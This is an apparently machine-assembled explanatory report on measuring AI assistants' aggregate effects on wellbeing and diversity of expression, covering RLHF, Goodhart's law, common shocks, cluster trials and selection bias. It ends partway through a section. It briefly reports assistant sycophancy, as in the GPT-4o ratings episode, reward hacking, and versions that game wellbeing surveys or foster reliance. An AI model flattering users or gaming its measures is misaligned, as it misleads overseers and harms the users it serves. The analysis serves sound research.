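# Aggregate measures of how AI assistants affect society: why the data are scarce and what happens when the measures become targets

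## What aggregate measures are and how they could enter training

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to answer questions, get advice and help them write. Suppose a million students ask the same assistant for help with an essay. It gives each of them a good outline, and each student rates the conversation highly and writes a better essay than they would have alone. But the outlines have a lot in common, so the essays end up more alike than they would have been without the assistant. The ratings don't measure this similarity because each one covers a single conversation.

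Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) give a small example of this case in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* They took 1,375 student essays on two set topics and had a language model revise each one under three different instructions, ranging from a bare request for improvement to an invitation to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. Quality rose substantially, but the variance between essays in cohesion, meaning how the parts of an essay fit together, fell by 70 to 78 percent. The essays came to differ more in the plurality of their perspectives and, when the instructions were specific, in depth of argument. A model of the same family did the scoring. No student took part in the revising, and students who choose among a model's suggestions may get different results. Either way, as Inoshita and colleagues point out, someone who scores only quality cannot detect the loss of variety.

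Variety between texts is different from richness within a text. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI wrote essays that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, with little change in lexical diversity, an index of how varied an essay's vocabulary is. Each of a thousand copies of the same essay could score high on that index. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses "homogenization" only for reduced diversity across users' outputs. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) likewise treats diversity as a collective effect of AI use, one that better individual texts do not guarantee.

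### How an assistant learns from ratings

Developers start from a language model that has learned to continue text, train it to imitate examples of good answers, and then improve it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces this last method to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on Atari games and robots, which Ouyang and colleagues extended to large language models in 2022.

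Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, reward values can be inconsistent. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' choices. It takes one prompt x and one response y and returns a number r(x, y). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

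P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a gap of 0.2 gives about 55 percent.

In the last step the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximizes, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes it, is

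average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new model's responses have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but each comparison still concerns a single prompt.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop in plainer terms, with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. These are per-conversation signals, meaning each scores a single response or conversation.

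The reward r(x, y) does not depend on what the assistant told anyone else. The KL term does not account for this either, because, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out, the optimum balances reward against drift separately for each prompt. Suppose the starting model offers outlines A and B equally often, and raters prefer A by 55 to 45, which is a reward gap of 0.2. The optimum multiplies each outline's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.1 the trained model offers A 88 percent of the time, and with β at 0.05 it offers A 98 percent of the time. Most students then get the same outline even though raters were almost evenly split. By the raters' standards this is not an error, since A is the slightly better outline for every student who receives it.

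### Aggregate measures and proxies

An aggregate measure is a number that describes a whole population. OpenAI uses "aggregate metrics" for figures such as the share of responses that get a thumbs-up, but those are averages of signals from individual conversations. If every student in the opening example is pleased, the average rating will be high, but it won't describe the essays as a set. This report is about aggregate measures that can't be calculated by adding up ratings of single conversations, and it uses two of them as examples throughout.

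One aggregate measure is diversity of expression, the variety in what people write. A simple way to score it is to average the difference between every pair of essays. A million essays make about 500 billion pairs, so in practice a researcher would draw a sample. Each essay's contribution to the score depends on all the others. For example, an unusual structure adds variety only while few other people use it.

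The other measure is user wellbeing, or how well users' lives are going, which a researcher might measure as the average answer to a survey question about life satisfaction. Wellbeing can be averaged over people but not over conversations, because an assistant's effect on someone's friendships or confidence builds up over months and mostly outside the chat window. A person can enjoy every conversation and still be worse off for having had so many. Both measures also describe one society at a time, so there are few observations no matter how many people use the assistant.

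Both numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcomes people care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples: step counts for health, test scores for education, and GDP for welfare. Similarly, a diversity score stands in for variety of thought, and a survey answer stands in for how well someone's life is going. The reward model is also a proxy, for raters' preferences.

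### Watching, gating and rewarding

A developer can monitor an aggregate measure, computing it at intervals without tying any automatic decision to it. It can use the measure as a release gate, so that a new version must reach a certain value before the company deploys it. Or it can train on the measure by making it part of the reward.

OpenAI's account of an episode in April 2025 shows all three uses, though with narrower measures. The company was using its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, while its main safety tests could block a launch. It had also just added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, in an update that made GPT‑4o noticeably sycophantic (prone to flatter and agree). OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later promised to let problems with personality and reliability block a launch, even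 if it had only proxy measurements of them. OpenAI said in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is much closer to wellbeing than a thumbs-up is, so OpenAI was already proposing to steer a model by something like an aggregate measure.

Training an assistant on an aggregate measure takes an extra step, because training requires a score for each response and the measure gives one number for everybody. For diversity, a developer could score a batch of responses together and reward each response for how much it differs from the others. For wellbeing, the developer would have to predict from a conversation how the person will be doing later, and base the reward on that prediction. In both cases the assistant learns from a proxy for the measure, which is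 itself a proxy for the goal.

A measure comes under more optimization pressure when a company uses it to gate releases than when the company only monitors it, and under still more when it becomes a training reward. A gate selects among the few versions that a company has built, although a company that keeps adjusting a failed version until it passes is in effect slowly training on the gate. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model itself to raise the score. In a post from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI gave rough numbers for this difference by comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, in nats. Best-of-4 comes to about 0.6 nats. In tasks such as summarizing text, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective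 began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach that level. No company has 60,000 candidate models to choose from, though a release gate is only loosely like best-of-n because it selects models rather than answers.

### Goodhart's law

Pressure matters because of Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy. By the early 1970s the Bank's economists had fitted equations that predicted the stock of money from incomes, prices and interest rates, and they thought these were accurate enough to guide policy. In 1971 the Bank dropped its ceilings on bank lending, the banks ended the cartel that had fixed their interest rates, and the authorities set out to steer credit through market mechanisms. Hacche's *The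 demand for money in the United Kingdom* compared the equations' predictions with what happened next. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation predicted too little growth in nine of the following ten quarters. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, was much more accurate.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, later explained the failure. Under the cartel, the gap between borrowing and deposit rates had been constant throughout the period covered by the data, so no equation could have picked up its influence. When the banks began to compete, the gap narrowed and at times turned negative, and at those times people could profit by borrowing money just to deposit it again. M3 swelled, but Goodhart thought much of the increase meant little for the real economy. He had stated the law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975,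 writing that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to the law.

Most people quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. This suggests cheating, but there was very little in the original case. The banks wanted business and were not trying to distort a statistic. The authorities changed the rules, the banks' behaviour changed with them, and M3, a measure of the money supply, no longer meant what it used to. Merely announcing a target doesn't make a measure unreliable either. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that M3 would become "as good as gold" again, now that the Chancellor had set it a target so ludicrous that nobody would pay attention.

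Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the errors in the score. If a company tests ten versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users report the highest wellbeing, part of the winner's lead is probably luck in who answered the survey.
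- Extremal: optimization pushes the proxy to values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary essays, unusual wording may well go with unusual ideas, but the most unusual wording of all is gibberish.
- Causal: the developer's own intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. Perhaps contented people tend to end their conversations warmly. An assistant that has learned to coax warm goodbyes out of people will collect more of them without making anyone more contented.
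- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the measure. If a regulator ranked companies by their users' wellbeing, a company could send the survey to its happiest customers.

Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants, so both can occur at a release gate. The causal variant requires an intervention, such as training. The adversarial variant requires a second actor, which can be a company, a user or, arguably, the trained model. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A model that learns from a reward can do much the same without any intention, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking.

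An incomplete target is not always harmful. Neth gives an example in which two goods, happiness and beauty, compete for limited resources. True value is the sum of the two, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. Total value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 in a world that began with 3 units of each good. In a world that began with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, although a balanced policy could have reached about 6.6. If approval stands for happiness and diversity for beauty, the damage from training on approval depends on how much diversity there was to lose, which per-conversation signals do not measure.

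## Why millions of users still amount to one society

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant has changed how satisfied people are with their lives. It surveys users before the switch and again a few months later, then compares the averages. With hundreds of millions of users, it can collect enough answers to make both averages very precise. But between the two surveys, prices may have risen, the country may have held an election, and summer may have turned into winter. These things affect everybody, so a bigger survey measures the total change more precisely but doesn't separate the effect of the new version from everything else.

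### Sampling error and common shocks

A simple model keeps the two kinds of error apart. Let Y_v be the average score while version v is in use:

Y_v = μ + βx_v + u_v + e_v

μ is the long-run average, x_v is 1 if version v has the feature the company cares about and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of that feature. The last term, e_v, is sampling error, the chance difference between the people who answered and the whole population. Its variance is s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of individual answers and n is the number of respondents. The term u_v is a common shock, a change that affects everyone in the society at once, with variance τ². Each version gets a single draw of u_v no matter how many people answer the survey. The variance of Y_v is therefore τ² + s²/n, and adding respondents reduces only the second term.

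Suppose, for illustration, that individual answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the common shock has a standard deviation τ of 0.05, and the feature truly raises wellbeing by 0.02 points. With 1,600 respondents, the sampling error also has a standard deviation of 0.05. With a million respondents, it falls to 0.002, but the common shock's stays at 0.05. Even if every user answered, the measured difference between one version with the feature and one without it would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than three times the true effect. The better version would therefore score lower about 39 percent of the time.

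To do better, the company has to compare many versions with the feature to many versions without it. Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that is really there) and 5 percent significance (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect). The number of versions needed in each arm of the comparison is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + s²/n) / β²

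| Respondents per version | Standard deviation of sampling error | Versions needed per arm | Years at six releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 196 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 114 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 98 | 33 |

Going beyond a million respondents gains almost nothing, because 98 versions per arm is the floor that the common shocks set.

An average effect as small as 0.02 points can matter, because it could mean that one user in fifty gained or lost a whole point. Among 800 million users, that is 16 million people.

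The number of versions needed depends heavily on the assumed values, since it rises with the square of τ/β. If τ were 0.01, or if the effect were 0.1 points, the formula would give only about four versions per arm. In practice the company would need somewhat more, because it would have to estimate τ from the same few versions. So a company that tracks its users' average wellbeing could notice a large effect within a year or two. It can also reduce τ by adjusting for the season or the unemployment rate, or by subtracting the change among people who don't use the assistant. Subtracting that change works only if outside events affect users and non-users alike and the assistant has no effect on non-users.

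The estimate of 98 versions also depends on each version's shock being independent of the last. A recession lasts through several releases, so neighbouring shocks resemble each other, which statisticians call serial correlation. Suppose the correlation between one version's shock and the next is 0.5, and halves with each additional release between them. The average over a long run of N versions is then about as precise as the average over N/3 independent versions. Companies tend to keep a feature once they have added it, so they would be comparing one long run without it to one long run with it, and the time needed would rise from 33 years to about 98 years.

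Serial correlation would help a company that switched the feature on and off at every release, because neighbouring versions would share much of their shock and comparing them would partly cancel it. By the same reasoning, about 33 versions per arm would then be enough. But the feature's effects would have to appear and disappear within two months, and friendships and writing habits do not usually change that quickly.

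### What experiments on individual users miss

A company can keep common shocks out of a comparison by randomly assigning users to two versions during the same weeks. Both groups live through the same recession, so u_v cancels when the company subtracts one average from the other. Only sampling error is left, and with the numbers above the experiment needs about 157,000 users per arm, which is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

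These experiments miss interference, where one person's exposure to the assistant affects other people's outcomes. Suppose a new version leads people to spend more evenings chatting with it and fewer with their friends. Each person who uses it loses 0.02 points of wellbeing, and their friends together lose another 0.03, whichever version the friends use. If the company gives the new version to a random half of its users, the treated group falls by 0.035 points on average and the control group by 0.015, so the experiment shows a loss of 0.02. When everyone gets the new version, the average loss is 0.05. Adding users to the experiment would reduce the random error in its estimate but would not correct this bias.

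Interference can also make an assistant look better than it is. If a new version writes more persuasive job applications, the people who have it will get more interviews than the control group. But some of those interviews would otherwise have gone to the control group, and most of the advantage disappears once every applicant has the new version.

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. In 1998 a trial in Busia, Kenya, began giving deworming drugs to pupils at 25 randomly chosen schools, while 25 others waited until 1999. Worms spread from child to child through soil and water, so treating one pupil also protects untreated classmates. If the researchers had treated half the pupils in every school, the untreated half would have benefited too, and the drugs would have looked less effective than they were. *A Bayesian machine learning approach to direct and spillover effects*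 (2026) reanalyses the data and reports unadjusted infection rates at follow-up of 27 percent in the treated schools and 52 percent in the schools still waiting. In the treated schools, 18 percent of the pupils in the analysis hadn't taken the medicine, and the comparison between schools includes any protection they got from classmates who had.

An experiment on individuals measures part of an assistant's effect on diversity of expression. The company can score how much the essays vary within each arm, which shows the direct effect of the assistant's suggestions. But people also learn to write from what they read. If users in the control group read posts written with the new version and pick up its habits, the two arms become more alike and the experiment understates the change.

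### One number for many changes

The model above has a single feature x_v, but a real release may change the assistant's tone, the length of its answers, what it refuses to do and what it remembers about people. The company gets back one average for all of these changes and has to work out how much each contributed, a problem machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. To separate the effects of 20 behaviours, it would need at least 21 releases even if the data had no noise, because it has to solve for the 20 effects and the long-run average. That many releases would take three and a half years.

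In a more efficient design, the company switches each behaviour on or off at random for every release, independently of the others. Each release then provides information about all 20 behaviours, so the same 196 releases are enough to study them all, provided their effects simply add together. But companies build an assistant by keeping the changes that seemed to work and adding new ones, so they would be reluctant to release a version with a random half of its improvements missing.

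The effects of an assistant's separate parts may not simply add together either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how a deployed assistant combines a model with system prompts, safety filters, databases and users' own settings, often under the control of different organisations. As more parts are added, their combined effect becomes hard to predict or to trace back to any one of them. In the paper's example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model writes its reply accordingly, so that a moment of stress ends in a formal report. If wellbeing fell at that workplace, the average score would not show which part to fix, or whether each part would have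 been harmless in a different combination.

Per-conversation signals mostly don't have this problem. When a rater prefers one response to another, the training algorithm can assign credit to the exact response the rater chose, and the next comparison arrives seconds later.

### Effects that outlast the version

At six releases a year, each version lasts about two months, and effects on wellbeing may take longer than that to build up. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who brings up their mental health with a chatbot ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but may point to a serious problem if it is spread over ten weekly conversations. The controlled trials of chatbots that the paper describes lasted three to twelve weeks.

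The more slowly an effect builds up, the harder it is to measure before the next version arrives. According to participants in a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues held, a change to how a social media platform ranks posts has half of its long-term effect on daily active users within about a month. If it kept approaching its final level at the same rate, that effect would be three-quarters complete after two months. Suppose instead that an assistant's effect on wellbeing takes six months to get halfway. When the next version arrives after two months, only about a fifth of the effect has appeared, so the company has to detect a change of 0.004 points instead of 0.02. The number of versions needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so it rises more than twentyfold. The rest of the effect appears under later versions and is wrongly attributed to them.

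One remedy is a holdout, a group that the company keeps on the old version for a year or more. Another is to predict the long-run effect from a short-run measure, called a surrogate. Holdouts remove the common shocks and give effects time to develop, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep updating the other group's version during the experiment. After a year, the company is comparing the old version with a series of newer ones and still has to work out which change had which effect. Interference also remains, because people in the holdout live among people who have the newer versions.

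### When the population, the assistant or the measure changes

All the calculations so far assume that μ and β stay the same while the company collects data. They would certainly change over 33 years, and they may change within one. Statisticians call this nonstationarity, and it can come from changes in the population, the assistant or the measure.

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Even if nobody left, a third of the later users were new. If the newcomers rated their lives half a point lower on average than the earlier users, perhaps because they lived in poorer countries, the average for all users would fall by 0.17 points even if nobody's life had changed. That is eight times the effect in the worked example. A company can correct for this by following the same people over time or by reweighting its sample, though reweighting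 only corrects for characteristics the company has recorded. Following the same people is also difficult because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people's goals change over the months they use a chatbot.

The assistant can also change during a study. In late 2025, Google and the education organisation Fab AI ran a nine-week trial of Gemini, Google's assistant, in schools in Sierra Leone. Their *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, because Google updated the app on 18 November. The researchers chose to accept the change because any classroom would use the latest model. They learned more about how Gemini would work in a real classroom, but less about either version.

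The US Census Bureau's survey of firms shows how much a change in the measure can matter. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers areas such as marketing and administration. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows the share of firms using AI climbing gradually to about 10 percent under the old question and jumping to 17 percent under the new one, and attributes the jump to the wording. Someone who saw the numbers without the wording would conclude that AI use among American firms had nearly doubled in a few weeks. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, gives 18 percent for November 2025 to January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at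 Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May.

The Federal Reserve (2026) flags the change of wording under its chart of the series, so a careful reader would not be misled. A survey office can also measure such a break by giving each wording to a random half of its sample for a few rounds, and then correct the series for that one change. Wellbeing surveys are harder to correct when the wording stays the same but people's understanding of it changes. If people come to expect more patience and attention because an assistant is always available, they may give the same friendships a lower score.

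### The Lucas critique

The changes described so far would happen whatever the company did with its measurements, but the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that some changes happen because policymakers act on what they measure. Economists had been estimating how households and firms behaved under past policies and using the estimates to predict the results of new ones. But people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour the economists had measured. For example, people spend more after a tax cut they expect to last than after one they think is temporary, so data on one kind is a poor guide to the other. The Bank of England's M3 equation failed in much the same way.

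In the model above, the critique means that β depends on how the company chooses x_v. Suppose that across many versions, users were happier when the assistant suggested calling a friend more often. Those versions made the suggestion when something in the conversation called for it, and people took it as advice. The company then makes the suggestion a standard part of every long conversation, and people learn to expect it and scroll past. The old estimate of β was correct for the old versions but doesn't predict the effect of this change, and a larger dataset from the same period wouldn't have fixed that.

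A participant at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described something similar on online platforms. A platform finds that activity on day 7 of an experiment correlates with activity on day 60, so its staff try to raise day-7 activity, for instance by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity then rises, but it no longer indicates day-60 activity as it did before.

Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that policy changes don't affect, such as people's underlying preferences. Doing this for wellbeing would require a theory of why some conversations are good for people, which correlations between versions and survey scores don't provide. His argument applies less to small changes within the range a company has already tried, which will probably leave old relationships roughly intact. But optimizing for the measure tends to push a company outside that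 range, as in the extremal Goodhart effect.

### Randomizing whole regions

If a company released a new version only in some regions, chosen at random, each region would provide a separate observation, and the comparison would include effects that pass between people within a region. Researchers call this a cluster-randomized trial. Having many countries doesn't help by itself, because they usually get a new version at about the same time, which leaves no region without it for comparison.

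People in the same region resemble each other, because they share an economy, a climate and a school system. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between regions. *Variability in the performance of preventive services*, a plan for a study of primary care in Spain, gives the standard formula for how much this resemblance costs. A study with m people in each cluster needs more participants than one that samples people independently, by a factor known as the design effect:

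design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing a cluster's size, m, by the design effect gives the number of independent people the cluster is equivalent to. If the ICC is 0.001, meaning 0.1% of the variation lies between regions, a region with 1,000 respondents is equivalent to about 500 independent people, and one with 10,000 to about 909. However many people respond, a region never counts as more than 1/ICC, or about 1,000, independent people. The Spanish study assumed a much higher ICC of 0.05, so each health centre counted as at most 20. It planned to include more than 850,000 patients from 66 centres, who for an outcome with that ICC are equivalent to about 1,300 independent people.

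*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) uses this ceiling to give a simple test of whether a trial is possible. The number of clusters in each arm must exceed the number of people that an individually randomised trial would need per arm, multiplied by the ICC. The paper's example is a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm, meant to detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of mothers still breastfeeding after six weeks. An individually randomised trial would need 385 women per arm. If the ICC is 0.005, the trial needs about 2 teams per arm, and 20 teams with 22 women each are enough. If it is 0.07, the trial needs 27 teams per arm, so 20 are too few, however many women each includes. Earlier trials had found ICCs across that range.

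By this test, the company in the wellbeing example would need 157 regions per arm (157,000 × 0.001), even with unlimited respondents. With 200 regions per arm, it would need about 3,650 respondents in each region. These numbers are large because the effect is only a hundredth of a standard deviation. The smallest effect Hemming and colleagues considered was five times that size, and even 100 clusters per arm would fall far short of acceptable power to detect it once the ICC is above about 0.02.

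The company would need fewer regions if it compared similar regions with each other or adjusted for their earlier scores. In planning the Sierra Leone trial, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* estimated an ICC of 0.35 between classrooms, which fell to about 0.07 when only classrooms of the same grade in the same school were compared. A fivefold reduction would bring the 157 regions down to about 31 per arm, which a company with users all over the world could manage. But the company would have to guess the ICC in advance, and guessing too low reduces the trial's power. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that if planners assume an ICC of 0.005 and the true value is 0.01, a trial with five clusters per arm drops from 80 percent power to about 71, while one with 20 clusters per arm loses very little.

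The choice of region is a compromise. Schools and towns are plentiful, but people in neighbouring towns talk to each other and read the same websites, so effects spread from one experimental group to the other. Effects spread less between whole countries, but there are fewer than 200 countries to compare.

### Cluster trials of AI assistants

Researchers have already run cluster trials of AI assistants, but on narrower questions. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI randomized 48 mathematics classrooms with 1,763 students. In half of the classrooms, about half of the lessons used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is meant to lead students through a problem step by step. Students in those classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher at the end (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Fab AI had designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.257 standard deviations, about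 26 times the wellbeing effect in the worked example. The treated and untreated classrooms were in the same schools, so students in one group could share what they had learned with students in the other. The trial also compared Gemini with ordinary lessons, which differ much more than one version of Gemini does from the next.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI assistant at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers (health workers with a three-year diploma) rather than patients, because an officer who had seen the assistant's advice for one patient would probably remember it when treating the next. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed for 2.2 percent with the assistant and 2.0 percent without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The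 results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting modest differences in rarer outcomes, such as hospitalization and death, would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Despite the randomization by officer, a configuration error briefly gave the assistant to officers in the control group.

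Larger studies are on the way. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes work with the University of Tartu and Stanford that will follow nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, tracking outcomes such as persistence and motivation as well as test scores. A study like this can show what happens to students over a school year, but because it covers only one country, it could not show on its own how the country as a whole would have developed without the assistant.

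### Staggered releases

Companies may find it easier to delay a release in some places than to withhold it. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually gets the new version, in waves and in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a plan for a trial in American schools, calls for randomizing classrooms or schools if possible, with a stepped-wedge rollout as the fallback, partly because schools would see that rollout as fairer.

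No researcher planned the best-known staggered release in this area. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates of its arrival with surveys of students' mental health from the same years. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook and subtracts the change over the same period at colleges that hadn't. This removes the effect of any shock that hits all students equally, such as a recession. They found that Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse and led more of them to report that poor mental health was harming their academic work. Further evidence suggested that this happened because students compared themselves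 unfavourably with others.

The method assumes that the two groups of colleges would have followed parallel paths without Facebook. Facebook did not reach colleges in random order, so the assumption could be wrong. But the setting had several advantages that AI assistants mostly lack. There were many colleges, and students' social lives centred on their own college, so much of the interference stayed inside the clusters being compared. The rollout took two and a half years, long enough for effects on mental health to show up while some colleges did not yet have Facebook. A survey of students was also already running before Facebook arrived.

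A quick rollout loses most of the benefit of releasing a version region by region. Stepped-wedge trials lose power when the effect takes time to appear, according to *Improving the implementation of perioperative safety guidelines using a multifaceted intervention approach*, the plan for one such trial in nine Dutch hospitals. If a company releases a version to all its regions within a month and the effect takes a year, every region has the new version before the effect appears in any of them.

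National programmes offer a chance to stagger a release more slowly. OpenAI reports a deployment of ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, across all 20 regions of Kazakhstan. If a programme like that reached ten regions a year before the other ten, with an ICC of 0.001, a simple comparison at the end of the year could detect a change in wellbeing of about 0.08 points on the ten-point scale. That is four times the effect in the worked example, but a change of that size would still be worth detecting. To detect a change of 0.02 points, a company would have to stagger a release over many more regions in many countries, start surveys in all of them beforehand, and delay the release in the last regions for at least as long as the effect takes to appear.

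## What selection does to a noisy measure

When a company keeps the version of its assistant with the highest wellbeing score, part of that version's lead is probably luck. This is the regressional Goodhart effect. The share due to luck is larger when measurement errors are large compared with the real differences between versions.

### Regression to the mean

Write a version's score as M = G + e, where G is its true effect on wellbeing and e is the error. Let both be differences from the average version, so that each averages zero. Here σ is the standard deviation of the true effects across versions and τ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are independent of the true effects, the scores have variance σ² + τ², and the covariance between G and M is just σ². When G and e both follow normal distributions, the best prediction of a version's true effect is its score times the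 covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

expected G, given a score of m = m × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

The fraction is the reliability of the measure, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. The formula also holds for the winner, because once the company knows a version's score, it learns nothing more about that version from the nine lower scores.

If the common shock from the previous section has τ = 0.05 points and true effects have a standard deviation σ of 0.02, the reliability is 0.0004/0.0029, or 0.14. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten versions scores about 0.083 points above the mean. Its expected true gain is only 0.011, and the other 0.071 or so is luck. More than a quarter of the time, it is worse than the average version.

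If a company could see the true effects, it would pick a version with an average gain of 0.031. Selecting on the noisy score gives an expected gain of 0.011, a little over a third of that. Testing 100 versions instead of ten would raise the expected gain to 0.019, and so would halving the noise while still testing ten.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, which is entirely error.

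Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which here means multiplying each score by its reliability. The company then expects a gain of 0.011 and on average gets it. But if all ten scores are equally reliable, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged and the company picks the same version as before. The choice can change only when some scores are more reliable than others. A version that scored 0.08 with τ = 0.05 has an expected gain of 0.011, while one that scored 0.05 with τ = 0.02 has an expected gain of 0.025, so the version with the lower score is the better choice.

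### When versions also differ in gaming

Versions may also differ in how much they raise the score without improving anyone's life. One version might end conversations so cheerfully that people surveyed just afterwards give higher answers. We call this effect gaming, whether or not anyone intended it, and assume that it has a standard deviation of 0.10 across versions and is independent of the true effect.

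The variance of the scores is now 0.0004 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0129, and the highest of ten scores is about 0.175. On average, the three sources contribute to that score in proportion to their variances, so gaming accounts for about 0.135 points, luck for 0.034 and true gain for 0.005. Compared with the case without gaming, the winning score has more than doubled and the true gain has halved. Measuring the same score more precisely would hardly help, because even if the company could remove the common shocks entirely, the expected true gain would rise only to 0.006.

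The winner is still slightly better than average because gaming is assumed to be independent of the true effect. Selection could do harm if the versions that game the survey most also tend to be worse for people, for example because they encourage people to rely on the assistant for company. The gaming term varies five times as much as the true effect, so a correlation below −0.2 between them makes selection harmful on average. At a correlation of −0.5, the winner of ten would be about 0.009 points worse than the average version.

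Both worked cases assume, in the company's favor, that it could try each of ten versions on a whole society, with an independent shock each time, and that the full effect would show up before the next trial. With one society and six releases a year, ten trials would take 20 months, and by then the winner might be an old version the company no longer wants to run. The company would also have to estimate σ, τ and the amount of gaming from the same ten scores.

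### Why the shape of the errors matters

The formula for reliability depends on normal distributions, which make very large errors extremely rare. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

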